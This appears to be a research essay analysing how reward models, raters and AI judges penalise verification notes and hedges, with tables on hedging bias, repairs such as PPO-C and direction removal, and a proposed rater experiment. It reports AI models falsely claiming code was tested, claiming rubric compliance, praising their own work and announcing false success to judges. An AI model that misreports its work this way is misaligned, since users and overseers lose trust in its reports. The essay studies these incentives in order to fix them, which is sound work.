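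How a developer should fix this depends on why the reward model penalizes the note. If the reward model has learned to associate the note with lower-rated code, more comparisons in which the code is identical and only the note differs could correct that. If the raters themselves dislike the note, the same comparisons would teach the reward model to penalize it more reliably, and the developer would need to change the instructions to raters or the reward.

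### When the penalty teaches the model to check

An assistant that can run its code has a third option. It can test the function, fix any defects it finds, and then truthfully leave out "I have not run this". Suppose checking lowers the score by c points, for example through a penalty on long or slow work. Suppose also that the untested answer with the note scores zero and, for simplicity, that a check removes any defect the rater would have found. Then the untested answer without the note averages d − qL, and the tested answer scores d − c.

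If raters don't mind the note (d = 0), writing it is the best option whenever checking takes any effort. With d = 0.405 and L = 3, the best option depends on how much effort checking takes and how likely the rater is to find a defect.

| Cost of checking (c) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Run the check | Run the check |
| 0.3 | Omit the note | Run the check |
| 1, or checking is impossible | Omit the note | Write the note |

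So a penalty on the note can be useful. When q = 0.2 and checking subtracts 0.3 points, the penalty leads the assistant to test its code instead of admitting that the code is untested. But the penalty d doesn't affect the choice between checking and silence, because neither option includes the note. The assistant gains by checking rather than staying silent only if c is less than qL. The pressure toward silence is therefore strongest where checks are impossible or burdensome and raters seldom find defects. Examples include summarizing a paper that the assistant cannot open and writing code that needs a customer's database or a six-hour test run.

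Agents learn to check more in some training setups. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 coding tasks with a reward based only on the outcome, as measured by hidden tests. Between early and late training, the average number of different checks the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. It also rose on three outside benchmarks, though on one only from 0.93 to 0.99.

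On separate validation tasks, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task and stage of training (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). The checks may have helped the agent find errors, but agents may also find it easier to write checks for problems they already understand. The reward in this experiment didn't depend on what the agent told the user, so the result shows that rewarding correct work can increase checking, but not that penalizing notes does.

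Cursor's *Composer*, which announces a coding model of the same name, is closer to the case in the table. Cursor trained the model to make fewer claims without evidence and reports that the model learned to write and run unit tests during reinforcement learning. The company gives no figures and doesn't say which part of the reward led to the testing. It also rewarded efficient tool use to keep the model fast, which could discourage additional checks.

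### Why a false claim can score higher still

The assistant can also write "tested and working" without running anything. A grader who cannot see what the assistant ran scores the answer as if the claim were true. The assistant avoids the work of testing, and the false claim may please raters more than saying nothing about testing would.

Suppose raters prefer the answer with a false claim of verification to the bare answer 60% of the time, and the bare answer to the one with the note 60% of the time. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 leads it to give the false claim 98.3% of the time, the bare answer 1.7% and the note 0.03%. A rater who finds a defect might deduct more for the false claim than for the bare answer. But if the extra deduction were two points, the false claim would still score higher on average unless raters found a defect more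 than about 20% of the time.

Halstead and Westover make a similar argument about OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. When a user asks the model to follow a particular procedure in its hidden reasoning, a grader who sees only the output cannot tell whether the model did so. Other things being equal, the grader would give the highest rating to an answer that claims to have followed the procedure. Admitting uncertainty should reduce the penalty for a wrong answer, so a false claim has the greatest advantage when the answer is likely to be right. In their test, the user asked the model to find a number's prime factorization by trying every factor. The model was more likely to claim falsely that it had done so when the prompt included a comment that the number was prime.

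AI judges that see only the final reply also can't detect faults that leave it unchanged. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated customer support agent. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs equally often because the text was identical. When the judge was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faulty runs and none of the correct ones. When it was given the same steps but asked only about the reply, the gap between the two rates fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

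A false claim may raise the score even when the grader could see from the answer alone that it is false. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), an AI judge scored answers against a rubric during reinforcement learning. The model increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user requested. The researchers treated this as reward hacking, meaning the model gained points without doing the work they were meant to reward. They regraded the answers with a prompt that gave no credit for such claims alone and required the judge to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met.

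A stricter version of this remedy is to reward only claims that come with proof. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), one set of models had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Some training runs gave a reward of 1 for a verdict with valid proof and 0 for anything else. The models in these runs stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout. For the date function, the equivalent would be to give credit for "tested and working" only if the record contains a successful test of the final code. This would remove the reward for the false claim, but an assistant with no way to run the code would still gain by leaving out the note unless the reward also gave credit for it.

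## Do human raters and reward models prefer answers without caveats?

Human raters choose hedged answers slightly less often than unhedged ones, and several widely used reward models penalize hedges heavily. The evidence comes almost entirely from phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" and from numerical confidence ratings, so it applies to verification notes only by analogy.

### What raters choose

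The most detailed count is in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models, usually asking how certain they were, and compiled the phrases the models used to express certainty or doubt. The list had 76 strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 weakeners, or hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". The researchers then searched for both kinds in four preference datasets used to train an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

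| Type of phrase | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Most answers contained neither hedges nor strengtheners, but hedges were 11% rarer in chosen answers than in rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. Raters therefore disfavored expressed uncertainty, but they did not favor emphatic certainty over plain statements.

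The bias is weak, but by the formula in the previous section, with β = 0.1, training on it could still cut the share of hedged answers from a half to about a quarter. The two answers in each pair differed in many ways, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers for other faults. One of the four datasets is described as synthetic in its title, so some of the labels may not reflect human choices. The search probably missed verification notes, because an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't call for a note such as "I have not run this".

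In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers by giving models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers got the lowest quality scores.

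Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors in assertive answers, according to the researchers' own check of a sample. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. An assertive tone could therefore lower q, the chance that a rater finds a defect, and reduce the expected penalty for leaving out a verification note.

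However, the instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusing lowered quality scores more than any other fault. In one example, a user asked how to make sloe gin, and a model with the cautious instruction replied that it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater might mark this down only because the recipe is missing. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that causation could run the other way, with better answers sounding more assertive.

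Their results also include a counterexample. At the same quality score, answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B. So an answer can earn a high rating without sounding assertive, at least to some extent.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data into a few recurring features, on the differences between the two answers in each pair. They then used a language model to describe each feature and a regression to estimate how much it changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. The table lists the features closest to caveats.

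| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 |
| Tulu 3 | Statements about being an AI and its abilities or limits | −20 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
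| LMArena | Clarifying questions, context or caveats before the answer | −4 |
| LMArena | A claim to be able to make images instead of an admission that it can't | −3 |
| Community Alignment | An answer that depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Tentative wording instead of direct statements | +3 |

Three of the four features with the largest penalties describe answers that commit to nothing or fail to answer. Raters have good reason to dislike such answers, so these penalties may not reflect a dislike of caveats themselves. PKU-SafeRLHF separates tentative wording from evasion somewhat better. In that dataset, tentative wording was associated with a 3-point gain, while definitive answers had a 9-point advantage over hedging or refusing, so the penalty may fall mostly on refusals. PRISM, which includes many conversations about contested subjects such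 as abortion and religion, shows that raters can also dislike too much certainty.

The Tulu 3 result is the most relevant to verification notes, since "I can't run code" is a statement about an AI's limits. But the same feature would cover stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I don't have opinions", which tell the user much less. In the LMArena result on images, users instead chose the answer that admitted the limit slightly more often. That 3-point difference may be chance, since only 7 of the 22 features in that dataset were statistically significant.

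Raters' preferences evidently differ by setting, so a developer who mixes datasets may be combining opposite preferences. Movva and colleagues also stress that their features predict raters' choices but don't necessarily cause them. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, including math and coding, so their results don't cover the untested date function.

### How reward models score the same answer

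Reward models can be tested more cleanly than preference datasets because a researcher can change a few words of an answer and score it again. Zhou and colleagues gave the OpenAssistant reward model questions about capital cities and varied the phrase that introduced the reply. Plain replies averaged 4.03 points, replies with strengtheners 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies means the plain reply should be chosen more than 99% of the time. The choices in the model's training data were much closer to even.

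The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' bias, but the two tests also differ. The hedge makes up most of a one-line reply about a capital city, while in the training data it may be one phrase in several paragraphs. The low score for strengtheners suggests that the reward model penalized almost any phrase added to such a short reply, so it might penalize "I have not run this" for the same reason.

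Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version trained on written examples produced more hedges than strengtheners, while a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback produced more strengtheners than hedges. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions. These results fit the idea that preference training discourages hedging, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the developers may have changed other things between versions, and the LLaMA-2 chat models had been trained on both written examples and human feedback.

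Leng and colleagues found that reward models favored stated confidence regardless of the quality of the answer. They took pairs of better and worse answers from the benchmark RewardBench and appended a line giving confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Both the better and the worse answers scored higher with a high number (7 to 10) than with a low one (0 to 3). When the better answer carried the low number and the worse one the high number, the models picked the worse answer far more often than without the numbers. Assistants trained only on written examples reported a range of confidence levels, while versions trained further on preferences reported mostly high ones.

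The paper proposes two corrections to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One of them, PPO-M, adds training pairs for the reward model in which the two answers differ only in their confidence. These pairs teach the reward model to favor high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score. It removes the stated confidence s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and scores the rest of the answer, which gives r. It then calculates

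γ = 0.5 × |r| × (s − 0.5)

and adds γ to the score if r is at least the running average of recent scores, or subtracts γ if r is lower. Suppose an answer scores 2 and the running average is 1. Stating 90% confidence raises the score to 2.4, and stating 10% lowers it to 1.6. If the running average is 3, the effects are reversed.

The next table gives the calibration error for Meta's Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

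| Test | Standard PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 6.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5 | 39.9 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 88.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

PPO-M reduced the error on all four tests and PPO-C on three. Accuracy stayed within about two points of standard training. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, both corrected models scored 8.05, compared with 8.00 for standard PPO. They were still seriously overconfident on GSM8K, where they got only about one problem in nine right but remained almost certain of their answers.

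PPO-M would backfire if applied unchanged to verification notes, because it treats confidence as appropriate when the answer is good. It would train a reward model to score "tested and working" above "I have not run this" when the code is good and below it when the code is bad, regardless of whether the assistant had run the code.

### A newer test, and a repair

The bias persists in more recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from AllenAI, and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used. One of the Skywork models led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time. Using questions with known answers from four datasets, the researchers compared answers that began "The answer is..." with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer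 is...".

They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The models often departed from this order. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the direct wrong answer ranked above the hedged wrong answer more than half the time. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer ranked higher 62.6% of the time.

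On average, the models also ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer contained the hedge. Each table cell gives the result before and after the repair described below. The first two columns of results are simple averages over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Loss of accuracy from hedging (points) |
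|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The repair works inside the reward model and requires no retraining. For any answer, the model's last layer produces a long list of numbers, the vector h, from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length one, as the hedging direction p. They then replaced each vector h with

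h − (p·h)p

before computing the score. This removes the part of the vector that lies along the hedging direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

After the repair, hedging had almost no effect on accuracy. On questions a model had originally ranked correctly, it still preferred the direct version of the correct answer 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. But on questions it had originally ranked incorrectly, it preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at about 70%.

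Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured whether reward models favored higher confidence on questions they got right. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen 8B model. For the Skywork Llama model, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it at 0.35. A developer would therefore have to tune the repair for each reward model. The researchers did not train assistants with the repaired models, so the effect on what an assistant writes is unknown.

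Developers could also correct the preference data. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users often voted for answers that complied with harmful requests over answers that refused. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, without measurably reducing its performance on other tasks. Developers could also reverse the label wherever an answer lost only because it contained an accurate note. However, those pairs would be difficult to find, and Zhou and colleagues warn that swapping labels may introduce biases nobody has noticed yet.

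### What readers do with a hedge

An answer's rating can differ from its usefulness to a reader. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the beginning of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...", and had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on 89% of replies that expressed certainty, 86% of plain replies and about 10% of hedged ones. So readers treated replies without a hedge as confident. The experiment did not ask about checking, but if readers also assume that an answer without a verification note was checked, many such answers would mislead them by leaving the note out.

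In further experiments, participants played 50 rounds in which they saw complete answers, gained a point for relying on a correct one and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, participants chose correctly whether to rely on an answer 97% of the time. Another group, which saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, was 76% accurate in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% accurate in the rounds where the wording matched the answers again. A group that saw five needlessly hedged correct answers started lower, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. In this game, misplaced confidence did more lasting damage to accuracy than misplaced hedging, though each group had only about 25 people.

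Hedges are much less useful if they also appear on correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), placing hedges exactly on an AI's mistaken turns reduced people's acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on correct turns. When the AI placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance dropped by 16 points on the mistakes it hedged and 18 points on correct turns overall, but neither change was statistically significant.

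Verification notes distinguish checked work from unchecked work, which is only partly the same as distinguishing right from wrong. These notes help readers most when checking would catch many errors and the assistant does not attach the same note to everything. Both studies measured reliance rather than preference, so they show that caveats can help readers but not that raters will reward them.

### Would the penalty extend to verification notes?

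Reward models may well treat notes and hedges alike, because the two often occur together, as in "I haven't tested this, so it may need adjusting." The hedging direction that Fein and colleagues removed also seems to cover more than the one phrase they used to find it. When the original and repaired models preferred different answers on RewardBench2, GPT-5.1 rated the repaired models' choices as more uncertain. A researcher could add "I have not run this" to a few hundred answers and measure how far their vectors move along the hedging direction. A large shift would suggest that the model treats the note as a hedge.

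Human raters have their own reasons to score an answer lower when it includes a note that the code was not run. The note means someone still has to run the code, and it may make an otherwise finished answer seem incomplete. The Tulu 3 result suggests that raters may also have grown tired of assistants describing their limits, so they could penalize even a specific note because it resembles boilerplate.

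But a hedge on a correct answer adds little for a rater who already knows the answer is correct, and Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking puts direct correct answers above hedged ones. A verification note still gives that rater new information, because correct code looks the same whether or not the assistant ran it. Many of the penalized answers in the human data also hedged instead of answering, while "I have not run this" can accompany a complete function. A note can also be a direct statement of fact, such as "Not run: there is no Python interpreter here", so raters who react to a timid tone might not mind it.

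The topics of the studies also matter. Zhou and colleagues tested their reward model on capital cities, Fein and colleagues used questions with short known answers, and Movva and colleagues excluded coding. A programmer choosing between two functions may care more about testing than a crowdworker choosing between two product descriptions cares about tone.

None of these studies compared the same answer with and without a verification note. The penalty seems more likely to carry over to reward models, which can react to a phrase regardless of what it tells the user, than to human raters. This is a conjecture, and for human raters even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The studies of hedging also cannot show how a model's false claim to have tested something affects its ratings, because a strengthener such as "I'm certain" is not a claim that any test took place.

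### An experiment on the notes themselves

A direct test would show raters the same work with four different endings. For the date function, they could be:

- no note;
- "I have not run this, so two-digit years are untested";
- "AI-generated code may contain errors, so please review it carefully";
- "I have run this on two-digit years and it works".

The last ending would be a false verification claim, because the assistant would have run nothing. The second and third are both cautious, but only the second specifies which check is missing. Raters should prefer the bare answer to both if they dislike caution in general, and the specific note to the boilerplate if they value information about checks. The three added sentences should be about equally long, and a fifth version with a neutral sentence of similar length would show whether raters just dislike extra text.

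Half of the functions should contain a defect, and the tasks should include summaries of papers that the assistant could not open. Half of the raters would see only the request and the two answers, while the other half would also see the record of the assistant's actions, which contains no test. The researchers should tell all raters to judge on behalf of a user who sees only the answer. Otherwise, raters with the record might consider an accurate note redundant because they already know the assistant ran no test.

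The question raters are asked could matter as much as the record. They are usually asked, "Which answer is better?" In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), annotators instead judge how well each version of an assistant expresses its uncertainty, including whether the wording helps users decide how far to rely on the answer. Their instructions also discourage formulaic and repetitive hedging. To evaluate notes about verification, raters could judge which answer gives the user a more accurate idea of what still needs checking. If they rejected the answer with the specific note when asked the usual question but chose it when asked this one, a developer could fix much of the problem by changing the instructions to raters.

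After the comparisons, the researchers should ask each rater whether they believed the assistant had tested the answer without a caveat. This would show how often leaving out the caveat counts as a silent omission. They could also tell some raters that the assistant has a code tool and others that it doesn't, since the missing caveat should mislead the first group more.

Researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference at the usual 5% significance level. The four main endings form six pairs, and testing each pair with and without the record brings the total to roughly 9,400. At a dollar or more per human comparison, an AI company and many university groups could afford the study. If the preference were as strong as the invented 60% in the earlier example, each test would need only about 200 comparisons instead of 780.

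Researchers could first score the same answers with public reward models, which would cost almost nothing. The remedy would then depend on the human results. If raters prefer the false claim only when they cannot see the record, developers should show it to them. If raters prefer the bare answer to the one with the accurate note even when they can see the record and know what to judge, developers would have to reward the note explicitly.

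## Do written grading rules penalize such notes, and are they right to?

Some written grading rules do penalize such notes. Moonshot AI says it trained its model Kimi K2 partly on written rules that prohibit disclaimers and hedges. Rubricon, a system that writes rubrics automatically, removes some criteria that reward caveats because it treats them as defects. The argument for both is good when a caveat would fit any answer, but it fails for a note that tells the reader which check to make next. Neither source tested verification notes directly, and Rubricon's examples concern invented data and labeled assumptions.

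### The Kimi K2 rules

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes how the model graded its own answers during reinforcement learning. For requests with no automatic check, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, the model wrote several answers, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs. The critic applied core rubrics that express the company's general values, prescriptive rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular instructions.

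The core rubrics favor short answers without unnecessary detail, natural conversation, and a focus on the task without flattery or commentary on the conversation itself. The appendix prints two prescriptive rules, neither of which mentions disclaimers. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user, and the other forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request.

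The ban on disclaimers appears only in the passage on limitations after the printed rules. The Kimi Team writes there that the prescriptive rules prohibit self-assessments, explicit disclaimers and hedging, such as "this may not be accurate" and "I might be wrong". The team acknowledges that such phrases can express humility, but says that they often lose points as "non-informative or performative", so the model may overstate its certainty. The printed rules may be abridged, or the passage may describe how the critic behaved in practice. The version revised in February 2026 contains both the rules and this passage, and mentions finer handling of uncertainty only as a possible future change.

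Both example phrases are hedges, but a critic could easily treat "I have not run this" as an explicit disclaimer, and could mark down "I have not seen the paper itself" as commentary on the conversation.

The rule against self-justification may have the useful side effect of discouraging false verification claims, because a critic could apply it to "tested and working". Suppose the bare date function beats each of the other two versions, one with the honest note and one with the false claim, 60% of the time. If the model starts by giving the three answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 would lead it to give the bare function about 97% of the time. In the earlier example, without the rule, the model ended up making the false claim almost every time. The two bans together would therefore replace false verification claims with omissions, which is an improvement but still leaves the reader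 unaware that the code wasn't tested.

Other parts of the training limit the rules' effect. Moonshot scored coding tasks with unit tests, so the rubrics probably matter more for the summary of an unopened paper than for the date function. The critic could also weigh the rubrics against its own judgment. It learned that judgment partly from preference datasets, so it may also have picked up the raters' mild dislike of hedges.

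Moonshot did train against some false claims. In instruction-following tasks, it added a check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. A separate judge model flagged sentences with factual claims that the conversation didn't support. These checks could catch a false "Having read the paper", but not the omission of a note that the output was unverified. The report doesn't compare models trained with and without the rules, so the rules' effect on such notes is unknown.

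### Rubricon's conflicting instructions

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of rubrics. For each prompt, a language model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds criteria for anything the rubric overlooks and removes criteria that seem misleading. Another model scores each answer against one criterion at a time, replying yes or no. That model doesn't see the original request or any record of what the assistant did.

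The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 health questions. They then scored its answers to 500 other questions with rubrics written by physicians. The trained model scored 20.5% higher than the starting model and 4.5% higher than a copy trained on rubrics from the strongest competing generator. The experiment shows that the rubrics can improve health answers, but it did not measure how the training affected caveats.

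During pruning, a language model looks for criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet. Its instructions list three kinds of such criteria, each with an example and a suggested replacement.

| Criterion the instructions call poor | Reason | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not fabricate data" | An answer that contains no data passes | The answer uses the values in the prompt to compute a result |
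| "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" | It rewards hedging over usable analysis | The answer states the assumed value and applies it consistently |
| "Provides explicit formulas or step-by-step procedures" | Naming a method is easier than carrying it out | The answer computes a particular result by a particular method |

The reasons are sound, but the first two replacements no longer catch some problems. An answer can use every value in the prompt correctly and also contain an invented one. It can also state that sales will grow by 3% a year and apply that figure throughout, leaving the reader to believe that it came from the company's accounts. If the answer had included the word "assumed", the reader would have known to look for the real figure.

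Another instruction, used when the system adds criteria, protects honest answers. A criterion may demand a specific number, name, date or quotation only if that content appears in the prompt, follows from it, or is common knowledge. Otherwise, according to the instruction, a grader that checks only whether the content is present will "reward hallucination and punish responses that flag the gap". The system should drop any criterion that doesn't meet this condition or reword it so that the correct behavior passes.

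The example of summarizing a paper the assistant hasn't read shows how the two instructions conflict. Suppose a draft criterion reads "States the number of participants". An assistant that invents 240 participants passes, while one that says it hasn't seen the paper fails. Under the second instruction, the system might change the criterion to "States the number of participants given in the prompt, or says that the number is unavailable". But the pruning instructions give "data unavailable" as an example of hedging that a criterion should not reward. Pruning comes after the additions in each round, so the system could then delete the revised criterion.

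The instructions are compatible if they apply to different situations. A financial forecast needs a growth rate, so assuming a sensible one is more useful than refusing to give any. But the number of people in a published study is a fact that no assumption can replace. The pruning prompt doesn't make this distinction, so the model using it has to do so for each criterion. The general guide to writing criteria adds to the confusion by recommending some that begin "Does not...", a wording the pruning prompt generally discourages. The prompt makes exceptions for necessary safety criteria and for cases where negative wording is the only sensible way to test correctness.

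A statistical filter could also remove criteria that reward notes. Rubricon samples five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, and drops any criterion that the stronger model's answers pass less often by more than 10 percentage points. If one of the weaker model's answers includes "I have not run this" and none of the stronger model's do, the difference is −33 points and the criterion is removed. If one of the stronger model's answers also has the note, the difference is −13 points and the criterion is still removed. If earlier training had taught the stronger model to leave out notes, this rule would pass the habit on to any model trained with the rubric.

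Rubricon's pruning would remove the criterion that rewards a note. This is milder than the ban that the Kimi Team describes, which would deduct points for including one.

The published results give pruning modest support. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers with their rubrics and with expert rubrics on four benchmarks, and measured how well the rankings agreed. In the first round, pruning raised the average correlation from 0.395 to 0.408 but lowered the correlation on one benchmark. The researchers didn't report the effect of each pruning rule separately, so the gain could have come entirely from criteria unrelated to caveats.

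### AI judges that credit claims of success

The Kimi rule against self-justification addresses a weakness in AI judges. Training has repeatedly led models to praise their own work when a judge's score was the reward. *SALMON* (2023) describes an early case, in which the reward model was a language model that followed written principles. The assistant learned to praise itself, to give high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, and to add unnecessary teaching material. According to Yang and colleagues, it appended evaluations that called its own answers helpful or perfect. The SALMON researchers added a principle against each habit, including one that told the assistant not to judge its own performance, and found them markedly effective.

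*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a similar problem. The Qwen Team trained a model to simulate agents' environments, for example by predicting what a terminal would print after a command. An AI judge scored the predictions on five qualities, including realism and factual accuracy. The model learned to insert assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

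The team based a tenth of the reward on automatic checks that praise could not influence. It also told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output was correct, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge. The team reports no figures for the size of the problem or the effect of these measures. The model was a simulator, not an assistant, but the inserted assurances resemble the false claims assistants make about their own work.

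In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how AI judges respond to false claims of success compared with disclosures of failure. The results therefore apply to verification notes only by analogy. The study used 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. In one kind of failure, an agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database shows no such change. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 (35.6%) ended with a claim of success and 753 (43.5%) ended with an admission or a handover. The rest were ambiguous.

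Five AI judges assessed about 300 runs, using several versions of the instructions. They could barely tell false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best judge rated the false success as more likely to have failed only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Advani paired false successes with honest failures, the judges rated the honest run as more likely to have failed in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs, although both agents had failed.

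Three of the judges scored runs with confident wording 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a 0-to-1 completion scale than runs with admissions of failure. If wording alone caused a gap of 0.3 and the judge's score were the reward, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a confident claim by about 20.

Wording explains only part of the judges' poor results. Hiding the agent's final message from the best judge raised its result only from 58% to 64%. The judges also did poorly on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where they saw only the agents' actions, not a closing message. Advani found that they tended to treat long sequences of actions there as a sign of success. The judges were apparently bad at telling from the record whether an agent had done the job, and a confident message made them less accurate.

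A preliminary test by Advani better isolates the effect of wording. When Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style, the judges' verdicts changed in roughly 20–25% of cases. In training, an agent that had failed could therefore sometimes gain more by making its last message sound confident than by admitting the problem.

The judges in the study were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, did much better at a related task. A developer could therefore probably reduce the problem by giving a current model the agent's records and suitable instructions.

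In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-4 judge rarely preferred persuasive text that contained no actual answer and was the same for every question. It did so less than 1% of the time. Claims of success seem to help mainly when they accompany work that might be right, such as an untested function that looks plausible.

These findings justify a rule against self-praise, but not extending it to admissions. Models praise themselves because judges reward it, whereas the judges in Advani's study gave lower scores to agents that admitted failure. A ban on disclaimers would add a second penalty to the one judges already impose. The wording of such rules matters because a principle against judging one's own performance, read literally, forbids "this function crashes on 29 February" as well as "this function is perfect".

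### When a penalty makes sense

A carelessly written rubric can also let an assistant gain points just by making admissions. Under the short rubric from the first section, an answer that contained only "I have not run this" and no function would earn 0.7 of 2.7 points, or 26%, while an answer with neither would earn nothing. If a rubric had several such criteria, an assistant could earn a respectable score by listing everything it had not done. Rubricon's pruning is meant to prevent this kind of evasion.

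In one of Rubricon's published examples, an answer received undeserved credit for a boilerplate caveat. A user in a Nigerian village asked whether the anesthetic lidocaine was available locally. GPT-5.2 explained which forms a pharmacy might sell, which ones only a trained clinician should inject, and when to travel to a better-equipped clinic. Gemini 3 Flash gave less specific advice and ended by saying that it was an AI and not a doctor. One criterion required the answer to say clearly that it did not replace an in-person consultation. Gemini passed and GPT-5.2 failed, although the physicians' rubric scored GPT-5.2 higher, 0.705 to 0.410. Rubricon removed the criterion.

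Readers also want work they can use. Someone who asks for a date function doesn't want to read a paragraph about the limits of language models first. A penalty on notes can even lead an assistant to run its tests, as the earlier derivation showed, if testing is possible and takes little effort.

The strongest reason for a penalty is that boilerplate carries no information. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant tests half of the functions it writes, and that 3% of the tested functions and 15% of the untested ones are defective. A reader who can't tell which ones were tested should expect 9% to be defective. A warning under every function that AI-generated code may contain errors leaves that estimate at 9%. A note that appears only under untested functions raises the estimate to 15% for functions that have the note and lowers it to 3% for those that don't.

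So a penalty on accurate notes also makes answers without notes less informative. Once the assistant stops writing notes, a function without a note could be either tested or untested, and the reader's estimate returns to 9%.

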